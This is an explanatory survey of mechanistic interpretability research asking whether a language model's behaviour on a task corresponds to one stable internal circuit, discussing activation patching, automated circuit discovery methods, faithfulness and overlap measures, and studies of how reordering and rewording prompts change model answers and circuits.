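# Whether a language model's behaviour maps one-to-one onto internal circuits when small input changes matter

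## Circuits and what a one-to-one mapping would require

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to explain those predictions from the network's internal workings, mainly in terms of circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts, together with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a given task, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

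Researchers usually write about "the" circuit for a task. Makou, Niu and colleagues point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that this assumes each pairing of a model with a task has a single stable circuit. Small changes to a prompt give reason to doubt that assumption. If a sentence is reworded or two names in it are swapped, a person would solve it the same way, but a language model may answer differently. Even when the model's answer stays the same, the circuit that researchers extract may change. How much this matters depends on what a circuit consists of, how researchers find one, and when they count two circuits as the same.

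### The residual stream and the graph of components

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for every token in the prompt. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream starts as an encoding of the token and its position, then passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP block (a small conventional neural network). An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones, weights them by how well they match, and adds a transformed copy of what it reads there to the stream at the current position. The MLP block works on one position at a time and adds its result to the same stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one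 score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token has a higher probability of coming next.

Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream. If *x* is the stream that enters an attention layer and *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are its heads, the stream that leaves is *x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + …. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original encoding and everything earlier components have added, so a head in layer 9 can directly read the output of a head in layer 2.

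This is why researchers draw a transformer as a graph with connections between distant layers. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that could read its output. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is the model that circuit researchers have studied most. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Every head takes three separate inputs. The query and key together determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies. Counting each input separately gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. The total is 32,491, as reported in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). A circuit is a small subset of these edges.

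Heads and MLP blocks are convenient nodes, but researchers can also use smaller ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, analysed five models with between 234 and 1,188 components each. When they instead used the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks as nodes, the same models had between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes each.

### Indirect object identification

The standard example of a circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their task was indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated prompts by inserting random names, places and objects into 15 sentence templates. They measured performance mainly by the margin, which is the score for the correct name minus the score for the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2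 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time and averaged a margin of 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, suppressing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, carries out this procedure, with three of the classes contributing most. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", where they attend to the first "John" and write into the stream that a repetition has occurred, and where. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) act at the final "to". They read this information from the second "John" and write it into the queries of the name mover heads, which reduces those heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

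The remaining classes complicate this account. Previous token heads and induction heads give the model another way to detect the repetition. Negative name mover heads make the correct answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads contribute little until someone disables the regular name movers, and then they take over.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information: the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. When Wang and colleagues separated the two, both affected the output, but position had the larger effect. A mechanism that works largely by position might well respond to a change in the names' order, even when the correct name stays the same.

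The published circuit contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout, and when they disabled every MLP block after the first, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task.

### Patching, on one pair of prompts

The evidence for claims like these comes from patching, which means replacing an internal activation (the numbers a component outputs) with its value from another prompt and measuring the effect on the model's output. Patching needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used the IOI sentence above as the clean prompt and ended the corrupted one with "Mary gave a drink to". This one-word difference changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John".

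Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether head 9.9, one of the name movers, matters. The margins here are invented for illustration.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the margin of "Mary" over "John": +3.5.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store what every component writes. The margin, still "Mary" over "John", is −3.5.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but at the final token replace the output of head 9.9 with its stored value from the corrupted run. Let all later components recompute as usual. The margin comes out at +1.5.

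The patch moved the margin by 2 of a possible 7 points, so the head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. To test a single edge, the researcher changes only what head 9.9 sends to one later component.

Patching responds only to differences between the two prompts. This is useful because it filters out components that register that the text is English, or that a name should come next. They write much the same thing in both runs, so swapping their outputs does almost nothing. The main pitfall is that the choice of corrupted prompt can also hide components that matter to the task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) works through several corruptions of an IOI prompt. Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" alters both the correct name and its position. If the two names are exchanged throughout the sentence, the correct name changes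 but its position doesn't, so patching with that pair will miss components that track position.

The direction of patching also matters. Step 3 puts a corrupted value into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, and tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. If the output requires both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, noising one has no effect because the other still works, so a researcher who only noises one component at a time will conclude that neither matters.

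Ablation, a blunter method related to patching, removes the contribution of a component or edge. The crudest way is to set the activation to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the activation's usual average as a constant offset, so Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead substituted the activation's average over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. Researchers can also substitute the activation's value on another prompt, which amounts to noising.

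### How algorithms choose the edges

Testing 32,491 edges by hand is impractical, so researchers use discovery methods, which are algorithms that select a circuit given a model and a set of prompts. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced one called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces the value of each incoming edge in turn with its value from the corrupted prompt, then measures how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model. If the extra movement is below a threshold set by the researcher, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. However, each decision depends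 on the previous deletions, and in one experiment Conmy and colleagues found that changing the order in which ACDC tested the edges changed the result.

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presented edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges together from two forward passes and one backward pass. EAP scores each edge as (*z*′ − *z*) · ∂*L*/∂*z*, the difference between the corrupted and clean activations multiplied by the slope of the output metric *L* at the clean activation. It then keeps the *k* edges with the largest absolute scores. The score is a linear approximation to the true patching effect, and it is sometimes inaccurate. On a task of completing Python documentation, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. Averaged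 over three tasks, EAP still recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did.

A straight-line approximation is least accurate where the curve is flat at the clean activation, because the edge then scores near zero however much it matters. Hanna and colleagues therefore devised EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), which averages the slope over several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts. Five blends were enough in practice. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they reached 1,000 edges, whereas EAP-IG gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the model needs for this task.

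### Faithfulness and overlap

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. To measure it, researchers run the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value. Following Hanna and colleagues, let *b* be the full model's result on the clean prompt, *b*′ its result on the corrupted prompt, and *m* the circuit's result. Then

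faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

which is the circuit's change in the output metric divided by the full model's change. With the invented margins of +3.5 and −3.5, a circuit that reaches +2.5 scores 6/7, or 0.86. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges. By a similar measure, with averages in place of corrupted values, the published IOI circuit reaches 87% of GPT-2 small's margin.

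The score is hard to interpret without knowing which corrupted prompt was used. A circuit with no preference between "Mary" and "John" has a margin of 0 and scores 0.5 in the example above. Hanna and colleagues corrupted their IOI prompts by replacing the second "John" with a third name, which brings the full model's margin close to 0. The same useless circuit would score about 0 against that baseline. The choice of ablation can also change the score.

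Researchers usually compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either. If two circuits of 200 edges have 100 in common, they contain 300 different edges between them, so the index is 100/300 = 0.33. That looks low, given that each circuit shares half its edges with the other. Two random selections of 200 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share only one or two, for an index of about 0.003. Overlap above chance is therefore easy to reach, and Hanna and colleagues often found values between 0.05 and 0.15 even for circuits that serve quite different tasks.

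Overlap also does not establish whether two circuits do the same thing. A transfer test checks this more directly by running a circuit found on one kind of input on another kind to see whether it still works. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a country from its capital with the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" gives "gems"). The overlap in components was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. A single overlap figure cannot capture that asymmetry, which probably arose because the category circuit was much larger.

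### Uniqueness, stability and specificity

In mathematics, a one-to-one mapping pairs each item in one set with exactly one item in another, and no two items share a partner. A one-to-one mapping between tasks and circuits would require that only one circuit in the model does each task (uniqueness), that this circuit is the same across inputs (stability), and that it does not serve other tasks (specificity). A model could meet any one of these requirements and fail the other two.

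If two circuits shared few edges but both reproduced the model's behaviour on the same prompts, that would count against a unique circuit for the behaviour. A successful patching experiment does not rule this out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that when patching a set of components changes the behaviour, this shows that the set is sufficient to change it, but other sets may work equally well. Wang and colleagues illustrated the problem with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which produces the answer. Finding only one of them would give perfect faithfulness but leave out half of the explanation.

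Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the regular name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. They counted the backups as part of the circuit, which preserves uniqueness here. They then tested whether the circuit was complete by deleting the same heads from it and from the full model, since a complete circuit should degrade just as the model does. It did for random deletions. But 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, and when the researchers searched for damaging ones, they found deletions that left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart in margin. So something outside the 26 heads still affects the task.

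If a circuit found on one wording fails the transfer test on another, even though the full model handles both, that is evidence against stability. A low Jaccard index between the two wordings' circuits is weaker evidence, because two samples of prompts with the same wording can also give different edges. A good test of specificity is to ablate the circuits of other tasks. If that harms a task as much as ablating its own circuit does, the task's circuit is general-purpose. Circuits for different tasks should share some parts, because any task in English needs parts that process English.

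Li and Subramani tested both stability (which they call consistency) and specificity on six tasks, and the results depended on the choice of node. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes and EAP-IG as the method, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. Yet ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With neurons as nodes, ablating a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task far more than ablating another's, but the recurring share fell to 3.9%, so neither choice of node gives a one-to-one mapping.

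Researchers have explained such results in four ways. One view is that each task has one circuit, at least in the sense of one procedure. Tigges and colleagues found that the heads that perform IOI can change during training while the steps they carry out stay the same. A second view is that different prompts use different circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) supports this with IOI circuits that cluster by prompt format. Makou and colleagues hold that different circuits perform the same computation, so a new list of edges need not mean a new mechanism. The most sceptical view is that no single circuit can be identified, because several structurally different explanations can satisfy every current criterion at once. Méloux and colleagues found such explanations when they enumerated the candidates in toy models.

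## How small changes in wording and order change a model's answers

Researchers usually measure sensitivity to prompts by taking questions with known answers, changing something that should not affect the answer, and comparing accuracy before and after. This comparison can miss many changes in individual answers. If a rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although twenty answers have changed. A circuit-level explanation has to account for individual answers, so the number of changed answers matters more here than average accuracy.

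### Order

A few-shot prompt shows the model several solved examples before the question. Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that reordering these examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and Lu and colleagues (2022) found that some orders brought models close to the best published results while others left them near chance. *Order Matters* (2025), which recounts both studies, compared reordering a fixed set of examples with choosing different examples. In models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and in GPT-5-nano, results varied about as much with the order as with the choice of examples, so the effect persists at least in recent small models.

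Early work also found that the order of premises matters. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2024) reported performance drops of over 30% when a problem's premises departed from the order in which a chain of reasoning would use them. Newer models look much less sensitive to order in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026). Each problem lists, in random order, the comparisons between neighbours in a line of 4 to 1,024 people ("Amy is in front of Bob"), followed by a yes/no question about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the list changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the premises in the converse form ("Bob is behind Amy") lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

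This is an easier test of order than Chen and colleagues' problems. Each person at an end of the line appears in only one comparison, and that comparison is enough to answer the question. A model that finds that comparison doesn't need to chain premises together, so the order of the premises may hardly matter.

The paired problems also reveal inconsistency that average accuracy hides. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original problems and 72.0% on the equivalent ones, but in 32.9% of pairs it got exactly one of the two right. Written reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more consistent. It gave matching answers on 79.2% of pairs with reasoning switched off and on 99.4% at high effort. In a separate set with 2,048 people, accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original problems and 65.0% on the equivalent ones. Jiang and Zhai also changed the presentation in that set, so length may not be the cause.

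The measured effect of reordering answer options also depends on what researchers count. In *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from photographs, shuffling the option letters changed the overall accuracy of three models by at most 1.4 points, and by up to 6.9 points on a single task. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) counted changed answers across 18 models that accept both images and text, and reordered documents, passages and images as well as options. The best models from three frontier families changed their answers 17% of the time on average, compared with 36% for the best models from four open-weight families, whose parameters anyone can download. Circuit researchers outside the companies that build the frontier models can only work on open-weight models, so they are mostly studying the more sensitive group.

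### Names, numbers and irrelevant clauses

The best-known test of changed content is GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They took 100 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K collection and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models relied more on matching patterns from training than on reasoning.

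Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models. Because the fifty variants of a problem are not independent observations, they fitted a statistical model that gives each problem its own baseline difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a significant change. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. One of the remaining models, Microsoft's phi-2, no longer did worse on the variants when it wrote Python code to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had trouble with calculation. The re-test weakens the original conclusion, but it doesn't show how current models would do, because all 20 are older open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

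The evidence on irrelevant clauses is stronger. Mirzadeh and colleagues also inserted a sentence that did not change the steps needed to solve the problem, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They did not release those problems, so later groups have had to write their own, two of them in Bangla. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when problems contained two irrelevant facts. *DAGGER* (2026) found that even models trained for step-by-step reasoning lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. Models are trained on far less Bangla than English, so these figures may overstate the problem in English.

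### Format, phrasing and how answers are scored

Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that superficial formatting could greatly change accuracy, and later work found large effects from switching letter case or a separator. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in otherwise identical problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of them, although "yes" was correct for only half. The same swap raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 81.4% to 86.2%. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found less sensitivity in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Including a single solved example in the prompt also reduced sensitivity substantially.

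Part of the measured sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. Many multiple-choice studies use log-likelihood scoring, in which researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token instead of having it write an answer. If a template leads the model to begin with "The answer is", all four probabilities will be low, and the highest may not match the answer the model would have written.

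Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how prompt templates affect results, using seven models, six benchmarks and 12 templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring. When the model instead wrote out its answer and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared it with the correct one, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The ranking of four open-weight models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Using a judge model made almost no difference on a mathematics benchmark whose conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions.

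The judge is itself a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may also depend on wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers need to measure a judge's sensitivity before they rely on it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges a pair of equivalent instructions for choosing the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing between two responses leaves more room for doubt than checking an answer against a key. Hua and colleagues' ARC-Challenge results barely changed when they replaced their judge with GPT-4o-mini, and human annotators closely agreed with the original judge.

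The human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence of stability. For the other 27%, whether the answer was correct depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this share was almost half. Rigid scoring seems to explain most of the large swings in average accuracy, but many individual answers still change with the template.

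This dispute matters for circuits because the margin in a patching experiment is also a comparison of next-token scores. A template that only changes how the model phrases its answer could change the margin, and therefore which circuit a discovery method selects.

### Why a changed answer need not mean a changed circuit

A rewording can change a model's answer without changing the circuit that produces it, if the top two answers score almost equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores "Mary" 0.2 higher than "John", and a rewording makes one attention head contribute 0.3 less to "Mary". "John" now leads by 0.1 and becomes the answer, even though every component does the same job as before and reads from the same places. If "Mary" had led by 3.5, the same shift would not have changed the answer.

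The reverse can happen too, because an answer is often a single token and many different computations can end in the same one. That leaves four possible combinations:

| | Same circuit | Different circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer** | Prompts from one task in Li and Subramani's experiments, where most of the heads and MLP blocks in each prompt's circuit recurred | IOI sentences in two formats: the right name can come out both times, but Franco and colleagues found circuits that differ by format |
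| **Different answer** | A maths problem with an irrelevant clause, where Qu and Gomes traced the failure to heads that ordinary problems also need | Two judging formats that lead to different verdicts, provided that the circuits traced for them differ as well |

The maths example comes from *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026), which studied Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Patching suggested that the model determines which operations a problem requires by about layer 36 of 80, before it fills in the numbers, and that irrelevant clauses disrupt this planning stage. Among the attention heads that read from the irrelevant clause, some pushed the output towards the wrong plan and others pushed against it. Amplifying the second group repaired about half of the failures. Removing either group on ordinary problems made accuracy collapse, so the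 model also depends on these heads when it succeeds. The paper identified a set of heads rather than a complete circuit, so other components may still differ between successes and failures.

*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) also gives evidence that a stable answer can hide internal differences. The problems list rules such as *F*(3) = 7 and *G*(7) = −2 in various orders and ask for *G*(*F*(3)). For 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Tao averaged the internal activations over each prompt and measured how far apart the different orders were, relative to the spread among problems in the same order. More accurate models separated the orders more clearly, with a rank correlation between accuracy and separation of 0.62 to 0.86 in three versions of the task. For the hardest version, the correlation was no longer significant after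 adjusting for model size. These results show that an unchanged answer is poor evidence of unchanged activations, but different activations don't establish different circuits, since one circuit can process both orders. The measure may also partly reflect where the rules sit in the prompt.

### Predicting which rewrites change the answer

If many answers change because of small margins, the changes should be predictable without knowing the type of rewrite. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tried this with 500 MMLU questions, each rewritten in six ways, for example by adding a misleading detail or by recasting a sentence as "It was … that …". Among rewrites of questions that each model had answered correctly in their original form, Qwen3-32B failed on 193 of 2,394 (8.1%) and Gemma 4 31B on 185 of 2,568 (7.2%).

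Their prediction uses three quantities:

- the clean margin *M*, which is the score of the correct option minus that of its strongest rival on the original question;
- the displacement *D*, which is the distance between the residual streams for the original and the rewritten question, at the last token and at a chosen layer;
- the gain *G*, which is the same distance a few layers later divided by *D*, so that a value above 1 means the layers in between have amplified the difference.

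A logistic regression combines *D*, *G* and *M* into a risk of failure, which rises with *D* and *G* and falls with *M*. To test it, Hu and colleagues held out one type of rewrite at a time, together with all versions of the test questions. They report the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. For Qwen, this probability was 0.869 with the clean margin alone and 0.953 with all three quantities. For Gemma, it was 0.787 and 0.910. Adding the type of rewrite as an input did not improve the predictions.

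The margin doesn't fully explain the failures. On 92 questions, Qwen failed on some rewrites and succeeded on others, even though all rewrites of a question shared the same clean margin. Hu and colleagues paired failures with successes on the same question, and the failure had the higher gain in 78% of pairs and the larger displacement in 68%. The score also predicted failures in a search over new MMLU questions, where 20.0% of the rewrites selected as risky failed, compared with 2.5% of those rated safe.

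These figures probably look better than they should, because the researchers chose the layers (52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen) after scanning the same MMLU data. On rewrites of ReClor, a test of logical reading comprehension, the three quantities together predicted Qwen's failures slightly worse than the clean margin alone (0.926 against 0.956), although there were only 15 failures to predict. Some of the MMLU rewrites may also have changed the question. An automated check of 100 questions rejected every example of three of the six types of rewrite because they did not clearly preserve the task, but the score did about as well on the rewrites that passed.

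Size and amplification also don't measure the direction in which the internal state moves. Hu and colleagues took rewrites that Qwen had answered correctly and edited its internal state, keeping the displacement and gain fixed but replacing the direction with one from a failed rewrite of the same question. Qwen then answered wrongly in 34% of cases, compared with about 1% for random directions of matched size. Two rewrites can therefore have the same values on all three measures and still lead to different answers.

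The harmful direction also depends on the layout of the question. In a later ReClor experiment, Hu and colleagues presented each rewrite with its answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. This pattern is easier to explain if the model was already close to changing its answer than if the rewrite switched it to a faulty circuit. But Hu and colleagues did not extract circuits for the rewrites, and a circuit that depended on the option order could produce the same pattern.

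## The view that each task has one circuit

The main reason to expect one circuit per task is that a model has far too few components to give each input its own. GPT-2 small can complete IOI sentences with many thousands of combinations of names, places and objects, but it has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Training also adjusts a single set of weights on all the text the model sees, so a head that learns to detect a repeated name in one kind of sentence can do so in others. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse helps models learn new tasks from examples in a prompt, because they can apply the same retrieval operations in new contexts.

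A model's limited capacity rules out a separate mechanism for every sentence, but the model could still have one for each of several common formats. Limited capacity also favours sharing parts between tasks, since a head that detects repeated names may be useful for much more than IOI. Greater reuse makes a task's circuit more likely to stay the same across phrasings, but less likely to serve only that task.

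### How much of a circuit recurs between prompts

Researchers usually average a discovery method's scores over many prompts before they select a circuit, which can hide differences between prompts. Li and Subramani instead extracted a separate circuit for each prompt. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC science questions. For each model and task, they:

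1. scored every head and MLP block on each of 1,000 prompts with EAP-IG, and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit;
2. defined the task circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits;
3. measured reuse, which is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, averaged over the prompts;
4. set the outputs of the task circuit to zero on 200 new prompts, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating a random set of other components.

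Llama-3.2-3B has 700 components, so each prompt's circuit contains 70. If EAP-IG had picked those 70 at random, almost no component would have appeared in half of the circuits, and reuse would have been close to zero, far below the median of 88.6% mentioned earlier. Reuse was lower at stricter thresholds. Components that recurred in at least 85% of prompts made up 60.8% of the average circuit, and those that appeared for every prompt made up 38.5%. Li and Subramani also tried relevance patching (RelP), a method related to EAP-IG that computes the slope differently, and found a median reuse of 78.4% at the original threshold.

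Li and Subramani added the ablation test because a component can recur without mattering to the task. They define necessity as the extra accuracy lost by ablating the task circuit rather than the random set, divided by the model's normal accuracy. For example, if a model normally answers 90% of prompts correctly, 70% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 20)/90, or 0.56. These accuracies are invented, but 0.56 is the average necessity they found with EAP-IG. Five of the tasks gave clearly positive values, but logical expressions did not, perhaps because most of the models were not far above guessing on them even without ablation. With RelP, average necessity was only 0.11.

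MLP blocks account for much of the reuse. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and a prompt's circuit can include 24 components. On average, between 20 and 23.7 of these were MLP blocks, depending on the task. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so high reuse is almost guaranteed in this model once EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks above heads. That ranking is unsurprising, since each block contains 9,216 neurons. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads make up between half and three quarters of the task circuits, so MLP blocks alone can't explain the reuse there.

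MLP blocks also complicate the random comparison. Li and Subramani drew the random set from components outside the task circuit and meant it to have as many heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. But the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B includes all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the random set. By the sizes and compositions they report, every EAP-IG circuit in the main comparison includes more than half of its model's MLP blocks, so a full match was impossible. Some of the 0.56 necessity figure may come from removing most of a model's MLP blocks, which would probably hurt performance on any task. The two Gemma models' RelP circuits are small enough for a full match, and their necessity was 0.11 and 0.08, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 for the same models with EAP-IG. The RelP circuits differ in other ways too, but the lower necessity is a reason to trust the reuse figures more than the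 necessity figures.

### New samples, new wording and further training

Within each task, Li and Subramani's prompts mostly share a format, so their results show little about the effect of rewording. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tested new samples of prompts and new wording. They studied how models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or an inanimate cause. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm". All their prompts had this frame, and the clean and corrupted versions differed only in the verb. Their metric was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things.

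They ran EAP-IG three times on each of four models, each time with a different random set of 500 prompt pairs. The circuits from different runs had a Jaccard index of 0.8 to 1.0, which is unusually high for circuits made of edges. The circuits used 1.7% to 13% of the edges, and two random selections of 13% would have an index of about 0.07. However, the three sets shared one sentence frame and contained only pairs that the model had answered correctly by a clear margin. The models answered both halves correctly for only 45% to 50% of pairs, so the circuits describe about half of the models' behaviour on the task.

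The circuits performed worse when Punzo and colleagues changed the wording. One test used new sentences from BLiMP, a grammar test set, such as "Lisa was kissed by the". In another, they kept their own sentences but removed the final "the" and replaced the nouns with names of people, places, organisations and products. A third test combined the two changes. The table gives the accuracy of the original circuit, with the full model's accuracy in brackets.

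| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences | 0.95 (0.85) | 0.70 (0.92) | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.33 (0.84) |
| Names instead of nouns | 0.69 (1.00) | 0.83 (1.00) | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Both changes | 0.05 (0.86) | 0.47 (0.84) | 0.17 (0.94) | 0.52 (0.94) |

The middle row starts from 1.00 because the researchers kept only the prompts that the full model got right. The other two rows are harder to interpret because the BLiMP sentences all call for an animate word. A circuit that favoured one set of words regardless of the sentence would therefore score close to 1 or close to 0. This may have happened in GPT-2 small, whose circuit's score fell from 0.95 to 0.05 when names replaced nouns. If so, the circuit's success on the new sentences is poor evidence of transfer.

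Punzo and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the prompts with names. The Jaccard index between the old and new circuits was 0.42 for GPT-2 small, 0.68 for Gemma and 0.36 for Qwen. For Llama it was 0.08, mostly because the new circuit was much smaller; the old one contained 94% of the new one's edges. By this measure, removing one word and changing the set of possible answers altered the circuits considerably more than drawing a new sample did.

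Their search for a backup circuit is one of the few direct tests of uniqueness. They deleted the original circuit's edges and ran EAP-IG on what remained, and the best circuit it found had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked edges, no remaining circuit exceeded 0.06. But the connection from the input to the first MLP block is among the most important in these circuits. If the deletions cut most of the routes by which the model reads the verb, no second circuit could work, even if the later stages of the computation had a duplicate.

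Tigges and colleagues studied whether a circuit stays the same as its model continues to train. They used Pythia, a family of models for which the research group EleutherAI has released 154 snapshots from training on 300 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to solve IOI with a different set of components.

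To find out whether the procedure had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's IOI performance passed through each of the procedure's three steps: detecting the repeated name, redirecting the name movers, and producing the answer. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could have contributed at that point. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles, and was similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits still differed in some details. The smallest model's circuit had no duplicate token heads, and copy suppression heads, which lower the scores of words that appeared earlier, help Pythia models with IOI but work against the correct name in GPT-2 small.

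This is good evidence that one procedure can persist while the components that carry it out change. It is weaker evidence about other procedures, because the analysis included only heads that behaved like one of the expected types. The test could have shown that the expected steps were losing importance, but not what had replaced them. Tigges and colleagues also used a single set of 70 IOI prompts, so they tested whether the procedure was stable over training rather than across different wordings.

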